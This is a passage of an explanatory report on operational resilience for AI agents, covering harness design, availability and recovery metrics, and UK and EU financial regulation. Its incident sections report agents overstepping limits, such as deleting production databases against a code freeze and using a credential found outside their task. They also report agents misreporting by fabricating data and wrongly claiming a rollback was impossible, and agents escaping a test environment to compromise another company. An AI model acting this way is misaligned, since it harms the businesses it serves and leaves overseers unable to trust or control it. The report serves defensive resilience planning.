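# Operational resilience and failure recovery for AI agents

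## What does operational resilience mean for software that takes actions?

Operational resilience is the ability to keep a service within tolerable limits during a failure and to restore it afterwards. Banks and their regulators already use this idea. It is based on the assumption that some failures will happen however hard an organisation tries to prevent them, so the organisation should decide beforehand how it will limit the damage and keep operating.

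That assumption now also applies to AI agents, a new kind of software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human involvement. Companies use agents to change customer records, issue refunds, run code and send emails. The damage from a chatbot's wrong answer depends on whether somebody acts on it, but an agent that goes wrong has often already acted, and shutting it down does not reverse a payment.

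### The parts of an agent

Suppose a small chain of cafés uses a purchasing agent. Every morning the agent checks the stock records, compares suppliers' prices and orders whatever is running low. Its model is a large language model, which takes in and produces text. The tools are the operations that the company's developers have made available to the model: reading the stock records, looking up a price and placing an order. The credentials are the passwords and payment details that suppliers accept as proof that an order comes from the company. The harness is the conventional software that runs the model, holds the credentials and turns the model's output into actions.

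The model cannot order anything by itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". For one order of oat milk the sequence goes roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model the task, along with a description of each tool and the inputs it takes.
2. The model returns a structured request: the tool "place order", the item "oat milk", the quantity 40.
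3. The harness checks the request against whatever rules its developers have written, attaches the credentials and sends the order to the supplier.
4. The harness adds the supplier's reply to the conversation and runs the model again. The loop continues until the model returns something other than a tool request, such as a final answer, or reaches a limit.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same division, with the developer's application executing the code. The model receives only the text that comes back from step 3. If the supplier's website accepts the order and then times out, the harness may report an error, and the model may well request the same order again. An exception to this division is that Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers before the response reaches the customer's application, so the customer cannot insert a check between request and action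 for those tools.

For the rest, every action passes through ordinary code that an operator can log, slow down or switch off. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides that code into eight components, two of which are easy to confuse. Sandboxing sets technical limits on which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. The permission model determines which actions within those limits the agent may take without asking. Either can fail while the other works. A purchasing agent whose sandbox restricts it to one supplier's website can still order 4,000 cartons there, and a rule that a manager must approve large orders doesn't help once code has escaped the sandbox and can reach the payment system directly.

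A sentence in the model's instructions telling it never to spend more than £500 is a different thing from a line of code that rejects any order above £500. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, builds this difference into his definition: a system counts as an agent harness only if at least one of its controls does not depend on the model's obedience. (Software testers also use "harness" for a program that runs a system against a set of test tasks, which is an older and separate meaning.)

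The harness's effect on safety is hard to quantify. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary experiments by OpenAI, in an evaluation it developed after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. The models' measured tendency to compromise systems outside the scope of the test could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI used the harness and instructions of its deployed products instead of its research set-up. That figure comes from the developer itself and from a single evaluation, so it can't be assumed to apply to other agents. The harness is also a separate layer of control only as long as the agent cannot rewrite it. Gertler and colleagues point out that coding agents now generate parts of their own harness code and configuration. They give the example of an agent that loosens a test, then gives a tool write access, then disables the approval step for that tool, none of which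 need look alarming on its own.

### Resilience, safety and reliability

A reliable agent fails less often. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows why a success rate is a poor measure of reliability. Two agents might each complete half of their tasks, but the first always succeeds on the same half, while the second has a 50% chance of success on every task. The paper's score for outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of repeated runs of a task that succeed. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0. An operator can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails at, but can't predict which tasks the second will fail.

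Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved far less than accuracy across 15 models released over 24 months. The sample predates the models of autumn 2026, so the gap may have changed. Still, a plan that assumes agents will stop failing would go against the trend they measured.

In most writing on AI, safety means preventing harmful behaviour, whether or not the agent completes its task. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for limits on how severe a failure's consequences can be. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. They also mention an incident similar to the café example. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made an unauthorised purchase without the user's confirmation.

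Resilience concerns what happens after such a purchase: whether anyone notices and can stop the next one, whether the cafés still get their milk, and whether the company can get its money back. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, adds recoverability to the list of things to evaluate when a system acts on its surroundings or retains memory.

An agent can have any of these properties without the others. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a financial firm whose AI system is accurate, fair, well documented and properly overseen, but depends on one outside model provider, with no rehearsed way to continue if that provider fails. The system meets every test of trustworthiness but is a serious resilience liability. Conversely, a purchasing agent that fails often would hardly disrupt anything if it only drafted orders for a clerk who could place them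 herself.

Resilience does not replace safety, because some harm cannot be remedied and every recovery plan assumes that the operator can stop the agent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt running systems, argues that a sufficiently capable agent may evade an attempt to interrupt it. A recovery plan is much less useful against such an agent.

### Availability, and what the formula leaves out

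The standard measure of whether a service keeps going is availability. Fox, in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*, gives the usual equation:

A = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

Mean time to failure (MTTF) is the average time a system runs before something breaks, and MTTR is the mean time to repair. A service that runs for 99 hours and then takes 1 hour to repair has an availability of 99 / 100, or 99%. Halving the repair time gives 99 / 99.5, about 99.5%. Doubling the time to failure gives 198 / 199, which is the same number, because availability depends only on the ratio between the two times.

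Fox concluded in 2002 that engineers had spent too much effort on increasing the time to failure and too little on reducing repair time. Repair time is also easier to check. Disk makers at the time quoted a mean time to failure of 120 years, which few customers could ever test, whereas repairs took hours or days. He also cited the auction site eBay, which had a 280-minute outage that April. One six-minute outage a week would have produced about the same availability over a year, and each one would have affected far fewer users.

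I would not carry that last comparison over to agents.

That last comparison doesn't apply well to agents. An interruption can stop an agent halfway through a task, such as after it places an order but before it records it, so fifty short interruptions may do more damage than one long one.

More seriously, the formula has no term for an agent that is running but doing the wrong thing. Say the oat milk supplier switches its catalogue from single cartons to cases of twelve. The agent's usual request for 40 now brings 480 cartons. Every order goes through, every response arrives on time, and a monitor that checks whether the agent is running shows no fault. If a manager notices after 30 hours, and the agent is also down for one hour of repair in the same 100-hour period, the monitor shows 99% availability, although the cafés had correct service for only 69 hours.

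*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, an older paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, partly addresses this by defining an outage as any period of incorrect service, including complete silence. Under that definition, the outage starts with the first wrong order, and the formula gives 69%. In practice, though, nobody knows when that order went out until someone investigates. Shelby describes a credit-scoring model as "continuously available and continuously wrong" and calls this kind of failure silent degradation.

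Even when they are timed correctly, 30 hours of standstill and 30 hours of wrong orders count the same. In a standstill the cafés miss some deliveries, while wrong orders leave a storeroom full of milk and a stack of invoices that remain after the repair. A manager who halts the agent on a suspicion also lowers its measured availability, so a team whose bonus depends on uptime has a reason to leave a suspect agent running.

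### Setting targets for recovery

Organisations usually set two targets for recovery. The recovery time objective is the longest a service should take to come back after a disruption: the café chain might decide that ordering must work again within four hours, before its suppliers close their books for the day. The recovery point objective is the largest stretch of recent data, measured in time, that the organisation is prepared to lose. An objective of one hour means saving a copy of the records at least every hour. (Regulators of financial firms ask for a further figure, the impact tolerance, which is the maximum disruption to a service that an organisation has decided in advance it can accept.)

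Agents complicate both targets. If an agent has been sending wrong orders for three days, an hourly copy from this morning also contains the error, and the company needs a copy from before the catalogue changed. Restoring that copy removes three days of orders from the company's own records, but the suppliers still have them. Rollback alone therefore seldom undoes what an agent has done.

The harm the agent can do in the three days depends on its blast radius, meaning everything it could affect with the access it holds before someone stops it. Here that is the company's whole line of credit with every supplier, not just the oat milk order. Containment is any measure that stops the incident from spreading, from slowing the agent down to ending its run. The chain might, for example, let the agent keep reading stock levels but remove its ability to order. The aim is a safe state, in which the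 stopped system causes no further harm and people can inspect and restart it. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez objects that the requirement leaves open what counts as one. For the purchasing agent, it would have to mean at least that no order is still on its way to a supplier and that the logs survive. Meanwhile the cafés need milk, so a manager uses a fallback and orders from a fixed list by telephone. A fallback is another model, a set of fixed rules or staff that deliver the service when the agent cannot.

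### Where the idea comes from

The engineering side of this goes back to a project at Berkeley and Stanford in the early 2000s. In *Embracing Failure*, Brown and Patterson (2001) argued that designers of internet services relied on assumptions that no longer held: that they could make failure rates negligible, that they could predict how systems would fail, and that maintenance was free of error. The last assumption was the weakest. Their evidence included a study of the American telephone network in which human error caused about half of the outages that did not come from overload. Patterson, Brown and colleagues described the programme at length the following year in *Recovery Oriented Computing*.

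Brown and Patterson considered backups insufficient because the major transaction systems of the day already had them and still went down. They wanted systems that detect errors before they spread and tolerate further errors during repair. They also wanted operators to test recovery code in normal service and practise with realistic fire drills. *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, a retrospective on the project, adds that recovery should cause so little disruption that false alarms are tolerable. An operator could then restart a component on suspicion alone.

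The attitude and the insistence on rehearsal both transfer to agents. An agent with administrator credentials also does the kind of work in which human operators made many of the errors that Brown and Patterson counted. A reboot returns a machine to a known starting state, but it can't undo the mistakes an agent has made in other people's systems.

A second line of thought, resilience engineering, grew out of the safety engineering community around the end of the twentieth century, according to Baxter's *Resilience Engineering*. It looks at whole organisations and gives the people in them much of the credit for keeping systems working. Hollnagel (2009), in *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering*, defines a resilient system as one that can adjust how it functions before, during or after a disturbance so that it continues to perform as required. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for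 resilience*, called the idea "hyper-popular" and sorted its uses into four groups: rebound, the return to normal after a shock; robustness; graceful extensibility, the capacity to stretch when events go beyond what a system's designers planned for; and the ability to keep adapting over the long run. Restoring the café chain's ordering service is rebound. The manager with the telephone is closer to graceful extensibility, particularly if nobody had written the fixed list in advance.

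The term "AI resilience" is also used inconsistently. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* collected the views of more than 50 experts, who did not entirely agree. Backup specialists tend to mean restoring data after an agent has corrupted it, security teams mean treating each agent as an identity with access rights, and infrastructure teams mean not depending on one model supplier. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to something broader, "societal resilience in the age of AI". Operational resilience is narrower than societal resilience. It concerns whether the people responsible for a particular service that relies on an agent can keep a failure within limits they have chosen and return the service to a correct state.

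## How do AI agents fail in service?

Three well-publicised failures, at Replit, Amazon and PocketOS, involved coding agents, which write software and run commands on the systems that host it. Software companies usually keep at least two versions of such a system. Customers use the production version, while developers test changes on a development or staging version, where a mistake should do no harm. At Replit and PocketOS, an agent working on a development or staging version destroyed production data.

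### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, spent 12 days building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which also hosts its customers' applications. The agent deleted his production database. SFist (2025) reported that he had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, and had instructed the agent to show him all proposed changes first.

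Replit's agent seems to have had few safeguards. Amjad Masad, the company's chief executive, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that an agent "in development" had deleted production data. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, which suggests that the agent could previously write to both.

It is unclear what triggered the deletion. Tom's Hardware quoted the agent's explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking". But a language model asked to explain an action generates a plausible answer from the conversation so far, which is weak evidence about the cause. It is also unclear how long the deletion went unnoticed. Lemkin posted about it on 18 July.

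The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a later post, which LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that this was wrong and that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) also reported that he recovered the data, but described the recovery as manual. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) nevertheless refers to "permanent data loss". It is an entry in a public incident monitor that uses AI-generated summaries.

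### Amazon, December 2025

In mid-December 2025 a part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, stopped working for about 13 hours. It was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* places the interruption in a single region in mainland China. (The database is a public catalogue of reported harms from AI.)

The Financial Times reported the cause two months later. According to Reuters's summary of the article, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people because Amazon never published its internal report. Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people before it changes anything. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding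 agent's mistake* explains that in this case Kiro had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected.

Amazon rejects the story and attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), which it says could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work. It says the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer enquired about it. Amazon also calls the newspaper's claim of a second outage "entirely false", although The Decoder cites a senior AWS employee who spoke of at least two outages.

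The two accounts agree that permissions were excessive, but Amazon's statement does not address what Kiro did with them. Excessive permissions alone would not have deleted the environment, and the public evidence is not enough to determine whether an engineer with the same role would have deleted it to solve the same problem. Besides correcting the role, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document about later outages first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor and that somebody then removed the reference.

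It remains unclear how soon engineers noticed the December failure or how they restored the service. The reports describe an interruption rather than a loss of data.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. The agent found mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

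Jer Crane, the company's founder, described the sequence the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent looked for a token, a string of characters that software uses as a password, to carry out the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete storage. The agent deleted the production volume in nine seconds with a single request to Railway's programming interface, which had no confirmation step. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too.

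Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes, but the deletion had finished long before then. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails while drivers arrived to collect their cars. The newest clients were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

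Railway then recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in its dashboard. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete and reproduces Crane's post of 27 April confirming it. The lasting damage was probably small, but PocketOS ran on old records for up to three days, and somebody presumably had to merge the new bookings with the recovered ones.

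Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited authority. Crane wrote that every Railway token carries full authority and that customers had requested narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, some limited to one project or environment, but admits that Railway's set-up process did not make clear which one to pick. Crane also blames Cursor, which promises guardrails against destructive commands in its documentation. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

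OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a "30-hour outage". That figure may be a misreading of Crane's post, in which he wrote that he had waited 30 hours for Railway to say whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again, with gaps in their records.

### Recurring types of failure

All three agents used valid access that somebody had given them or left where they could find it. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's interface handled the PocketOS request exactly as it would have handled one from a customer's automated scripts. A credential check shows that a request comes from someone with access to an account, but not that the account's owner wants the result. An operator assessing an agent's blast radius therefore has to include every credential in every file the agent can read, and consider everything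 each credential permits, not just its intended use.

Written instructions did not stop either agent. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, and PocketOS's project rules prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. No code enforced the freeze or the rules, and Crane called such instructions "advisory, not enforcing".

A backup that an agent can delete protects against disk failure but not against the agent. PocketOS recovered from a copy that Crane did not know about and that his company's token evidently could not erase. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but its API deleted data immediately. Abdelwahab says Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the API. With that window in place, noticing the deletion within 10 minutes would have left ample time to reverse it.

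Errors can also accumulate over small steps. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and the steps are independent, a 100-step task has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no error. Real steps are rarely independent, because an agent builds on its earlier results. Abdelwahab writes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes matters worse. He offers no data for this, and a hosting company has an interest in blaming the agent, but the events at PocketOS fit his description. The agent there tried to fix a problem by deleting something, lacked the means to do it, and went looking for them.

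An error can accumulate even when every step looks correct. Suppose the café chain's harness records each delivery of 40 cases of oat milk, with 12 cartons in a case, as 40 cartons. The cafés use 40 cartons a day, so the stock record falls to zero and the agent orders 40 more cases the next morning. Each order is correct according to the record, but the storeroom gains 440 cartons a day.

In a runaway loop, the agent repeats an action because the harness has no rule that ends the run. A purchasing agent that reorders every 30 seconds because of false error messages will place 120 orders an hour. A cap on steps or spending contains this kind of failure. None of the three incidents was a runaway loop, and a cap would not have helped at PocketOS, where a single request caused the failure.

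False reports make recovery harder. An agent may report success on a task it has not completed, and according to the OECD's entry on Replit, the agent there fabricated data to cover up its error. The false report that came closest to causing permanent harm in that case was the agent's claim that a rollback would not work. Lemkin would have given up on his data if he had believed it, and Vanlightly, writing about what happens after AI goes wrong, calls it lucky that he went against the advice. Other software can also give false reports. Railway's dashboard showed backups as unavailable when the company still had them. After an incident, an operator should check the database and the provider's stored copies directly, and verify the agent's account too.

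Faults can spread when one agent's output becomes another's input. The café chain might have a second agent that pays any invoice whose quantity matches the order. The order and the invoice are both for 40, so the second agent pays for twelve times as much milk as anyone wanted. As far as the reports show, each of the three incidents involved a single agent. But Perez recounts that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were meant to be isolated during a test in July 2026, found a way to communicate before 700 of them compromised the AI company Hugging Face.

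### How often does anything stop a harmful system?

Perez also looked for a broader pattern in a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents. After he removed those in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

Perez defines a stop as an action that interrupts the system while the harm is still going on. It can be a technical cut-off inside the system, a company's decision to withdraw it, a cut-off by a platform or cloud provider, or an order from a court or government agency. Withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count. In 2016 a security robot collided with a small child in a Silicon Valley shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez classifies the case as having no stop. The distinction is hard to apply consistently,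 however. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018 as a stop, although one of its cars had already killed a pedestrian.

By this definition, nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80%. In the other 241, the most common reason the system stopped was a company's own decision (76 cases), and the least common was a technical cut-off (32). The unstopped incidents vary widely, and in some the system did harm for years while its critics went to court. The deletion at PocketOS would presumably also count as unstopped, because it was over before anyone could react.

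Before Perez resolved any disagreements, the two models had given the same answer on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents. That sounds better than it is, because two coders who both answer "no stop" most of the time will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perez reports a kappa of 0.46, which implies that the models would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement was slightly less than halfway between that level and perfect agreement. They agreed in only 60% of incidents (kappa 0.32) on whether a stop would have been feasible.

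Perez settled the disagreements by reviewing them himself and applying rules he had registered beforehand. When a case was still too close to call, he generally decided it against his own thesis. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed, and changed five. The main result holds up well, since 82.6% of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically had no stop, but the finer distinctions are less secure.

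The table groups the incidents by how autonomous the system was. The totals, percentages and last two columns come from Perez, and the other counts are calculated from his figures.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 155 (17.6%) | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 (22.9%) | 103 | 34 | 25 |
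| Agentic | 120 | 38 (31.7%) | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Agentic systems were stopped most often, even when Perez controls for the type of harm. He leaves open whether this is because people are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous, and he warns that the autonomy labels were among the least reliable.

Across all types, the most common obstacle was that nobody had the legal authority to order a stop that was technically possible. Deepfakes and similar material account for much of that result, because Perez's rules classify them as legal gaps by default. For agentic systems, however, he concludes that the usual obstacle is a lack of technical capacity to stop them.

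In Perez's own data, 47 of the 82 agentic incidents that nothing stopped had a stop available that nobody used, while in 30 the technology to stop them did not exist. The 47 may be too high, since the models' labels often differed on whether a stop was available or merely possible, and one of Perez's rules counted unresolved cases as available. Even so, it is a reason to ask who is watching an agent and whether they are willing to halt it, as well as whether it has an off switch.

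Perez's agentic category also includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots, and 81 of its 120 incidents involved physical harm. Of the 30 cases in which the technology was missing, 15 concerned vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents, which is very little evidence about agents that place orders or manage databases.

### What incident records leave out

An incident database leaves out uneventful runs, so it cannot give a failure rate. Ten deletions produce the same ten entries whether they occurred in 10,000 runs or 10 million. The 80% figure is also not the probability that the next harmful agent will run unchecked. Perez notes that a case is less likely to reach the database if someone stops the agent before it does harm, so the share of failures stopped in time is probably higher than his figures suggest.

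Public reports are also a selective sample of failures. Lemkin and Crane both posted on X, and Crane asked reporters to contact him. The Amazon interruption became widely known because employees talked to a newspaper two months later. Amazon said no customer had asked about it. A firm that loses a database and restores it overnight has little reason to tell anyone. Silent degradation is probably reported even less often, because someone has to notice the wrong results first. The median incident in Perez's data dates from 2024, so many of the incidents predate the agents that companies run in 2026.

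Early reports can also outlast later corrections. Crane published his account before Railway had recovered the data, and the OECD's entry still lists "significant data loss". Its entry on Replit has the same problem. A reader relying on those two entries would conclude that both databases were permanently lost, although Lemkin and Crane each got their data back.

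## What do resilience frameworks ask of an organisation that runs agents?

The most detailed rules on operational resilience come from financial regulators. In the UK, these are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which looks after consumers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Their policy, published in March 2021, covers any technology, including agents, but it works better for systems that stop than for systems that keep running but do the wrong thing.

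### The UK regime, step by step

The UK operational resilience rules apply to banks, building societies, insurers, payment and e-money firms and certain investment firms, according to JD Supra's *New operational resilience requirements and guidance for UK financial services firms*. The PRA's *Operational resilience* (2022) sets out, in order, the steps the regulator expects firms to take. Suppose a payments company uses an agent to decide customers' refund claims on card payments.

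The company first identifies its important business services. These are services the company provides to outside customers that, if disrupted, could cause those customers intolerable harm or endanger the wider financial system. Refunds would probably qualify, but payroll would not because it is internal. The agent is one of the things the refund service depends on, rather than a service itself.

The company then sets an impact tolerance, or maximum tolerable disruption, for each service. The regulators' definition, which Saunders quotes in *Building an Operational Resilience Framework*, measures this by "a length of time in addition to any other relevant metrics". The company has to assume the disruption has already happened, so it can't justify a generous limit by arguing that an outage is unlikely.

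The limit belongs at the point where harm becomes intolerable. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Indicators of Harm* (2025) gives insurers a scale for judging this. A short-lived problem that the firm has put right counts as inconvenience, and a financial loss that the firm can still remedy counts as harm. The scale can also account for the percentage of customers or transactions affected. A refund that arrives two days late with an apology is an inconvenience. A customer who loses her flat because the company wrongly refused a £900 claim has suffered harm that a later payment won't repair. Banks and insurers answer to both the PRA and the FCA, and may need two tolerances for the same service because the PRA is mainly concerned with the firm's own soundness and the FCA with its customers.

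In the third step, mapping, the company documents the people, processes, technology, premises and information that each service depends on. For refunds, the map would include the model and its supplier, the harness, the credentials, the payment network, the customer records and the staff who take over difficult claims. A good map reveals weaknesses, such as a single token that can both issue refunds and delete records.

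Finally, the company tests whether it could stay within its tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. Under the FCA's rules, firms should consider the loss of a supplier and the corruption or deletion of critical data, among other things. A good test, based on the PocketOS incident, would be an agent deleting the claims database and every backup its token can reach.

The board has to approve the services and tolerances, and the firm keeps a written self-assessment. In the first year, regulators wanted only as much mapping and testing as a firm needed to set its tolerances and find its vulnerabilities (PwC, 2021). The transition ended in March 2025, and firms now have to be able to stay within their tolerances.

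### Which frameworks have legal force?

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most kinds of financial firm in the Union since January 2025. According to Shelby, its main parts are managing information and communication technology (ICT) risks, classifying and reporting incidents, testing, and managing outside suppliers, with direct oversight of the suppliers that matter most to the sector.

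DORA is more specific about technology than the UK rules. A firm must set recovery time and recovery point objectives for each of its functions. If it restores backups on its own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the source. A firm that stored its only backups in the volume they were meant to protect, as PocketOS apparently believed it had, would have trouble meeting that requirement. DORA also requires firms to protect data integrity and check it after a recovery. But integrity checks may not reveal mistaken actions that were recorded accurately, such as 300 refunds that the company should never have paid.

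The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from around the world, published its *Principles for Operational Resilience* in 2021. The seven principles cover governance, operational risk, business continuity, mapping, outside suppliers, incident management and ICT. They resemble the UK regime and include a "tolerance for disruption" for each critical operation. The Committee has no legal authority over any bank, so the principles bind a bank only where a national regulator has put them into its own rules.

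The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is for organisations of any kind and groups the outcomes of good security under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Under "recover", an organisation verifies a backup before restoring from it and verifies the restored system before declaring normal service. The framework is voluntary, although a 2017 executive order told US federal agencies to use it and a customer can demand it in a contract. It doesn't require an organisation to decide how much disruption its customers can bear.

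| Framework | Whom it addresses | Legal force | What it starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK operational resilience rules | Banks, insurers, payment firms and some others | Binding | A service and its impact tolerance |
| DORA | Most financial firms in the EU and their critical ICT suppliers | Binding | ICT systems and the functions they support |
| Basel principles | Banks, through their supervisors | None until a national regulator adopts them | Critical operations |
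| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Any organisation | Voluntary | Cybersecurity outcomes |

The café chain from the earlier example falls under neither binding framework, and a software firm such as PocketOS would normally encounter them only through a customer in finance. Most companies that run agents can use these methods but are not required to.

### Why an agent is already in scope

According to Shelby, the rules clearly cover AI systems at any firm they bind. Under DORA, an AI system that supports a financial service is ICT, so all the duties on testing, incidents and suppliers apply to it. Under the UK rules, it is a resource that a service depends on, so the firm must include it in the map and the scenario tests. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the UK regulators agree that existing regimes already apply to AI, and that the regulators do not propose AI-specific rules.

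An agent can fall within a framework's scope and still be missing from the firm's register of dependencies. Shelby argues that AI often enters a firm inside a supplier's product, or through a team that adds it to a workflow without updating the register. Model-risk and data-science teams typically check whether the AI is accurate and fair, while a separate resilience team handles continuity, and the two groups rarely share a register. He doesn't say how many firms have this problem, but agents seem particularly prone to it. One new tool can let an existing assistant pay refunds instead of only drafting them, without anyone buying or installing anything.

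### What regulators said about AI in 2026

The joint statement by the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury in May 2026 was mostly about attackers. It warned that the cyber capabilities of the most advanced models already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner, at greater speed and scale and lower cost. It said firms should make sure their boards understand the threat, fix vulnerabilities faster, keep track of outside software, limit access to their networks and be able to recover quickly. A footnote says the statement is not intended to introduce new expectations. The statement doesn't mention agents, but its advice on access would still help a firm whose own agent goes wrong, because narrow permissions limit what the agent can do as well as what an attacker can do with a stolen credential.

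In June the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, proposed non-binding "sound practices" for firms that use AI. CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that they include limits on what agents can do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set amount.

In October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice that cover agents. The examples create no new requirements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the FCA wants firms to include their dependencies on AI models in their resilience planning and to test suppliers' assurances. One firm had built a product around a single model and had to redesign it when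 the supplier retired the model. The existing regime handles this kind of ordinary supplier failure well, because the firm could have mapped the dependency and tested how it would cope with losing the model.

The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* describes FCA guidance, published in November, that deals directly with agents. It focuses mainly on agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. A firm remains responsible for such an agent even if another company supplies it. Firms must also consider whether to accept payments that a customer's own agent instructs, and what liabilities would follow. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, the regulator expects firms to understand the controls they need "in real time and in stress situations". That wording suits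 agents better than a limit in hours, but each firm still has to work out what to measure.

The FCA has also said that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Regulators would then learn about some near-misses, which rarely appear in public incident databases.

The number of financial firms this affects is uncertain. Legal 500 reports on a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed agents, but the sample does not represent the whole sector. Most of those agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. An agent that only advises a clerk poses a much smaller problem than one that pays refunds itself.

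### What a limit in hours misses

Shelby mainly objects that silent degradation never breaches a limit on hours of outage, because the service stays up. Distributed systems engineers call a related problem grey failure, in which a component neither works properly nor fails outright. Shelby thinks this is the normal way for AI to fail.

A model can degrade because its inputs change, as when a lender moves into a new group of customers, or because the supplier replaces the model behind the same interface. The same input can also produce different outputs, so an investigator may not be able to reproduce an error. An attacker can hide instructions in text that an agent reads (prompt injection), and the agent could follow them without any system going down.

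The criticism applies more to common practice than to the rules. The regulators' definition has always allowed "other relevant metrics", and the FCA's list of scenarios includes corrupted data. In October 2025 the Bank of England, PRA and FCA published *Effective practices* (2025), a joint paper on recovery from cyber-attacks. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that the most mature firms, mainly large and complex ones, had considered tolerances that go beyond duration, such as the value and volume of what an attack disrupts. A payments company can therefore set a limit on wrong refunds without a change in the law, but counting only hours won't prompt it to do so.

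### Shelby's proposal

Shelby would extend the impact tolerance to correctness. A firm decides in advance how inaccurate a service can become before it counts as failed, even if it is still responding. The firm monitors the inputs for changes and regularly runs test cases with known answers to detect when the service crosses that threshold. It then switches to its fallback.

He also sorts AI dependencies by two properties. Criticality is how much an important service would suffer if the AI failed. Substitutability is how easily the firm could carry on without it. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort, degradable if the service could fall back on staff or fixed rules within its tolerance, and irreducible if there is no workable alternative. The combinations give four tiers:

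| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, seek assurance from the supplier, plan an exit and try to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI, and rehearse doing so |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain and monitor it, and watch for it spreading into critical services |
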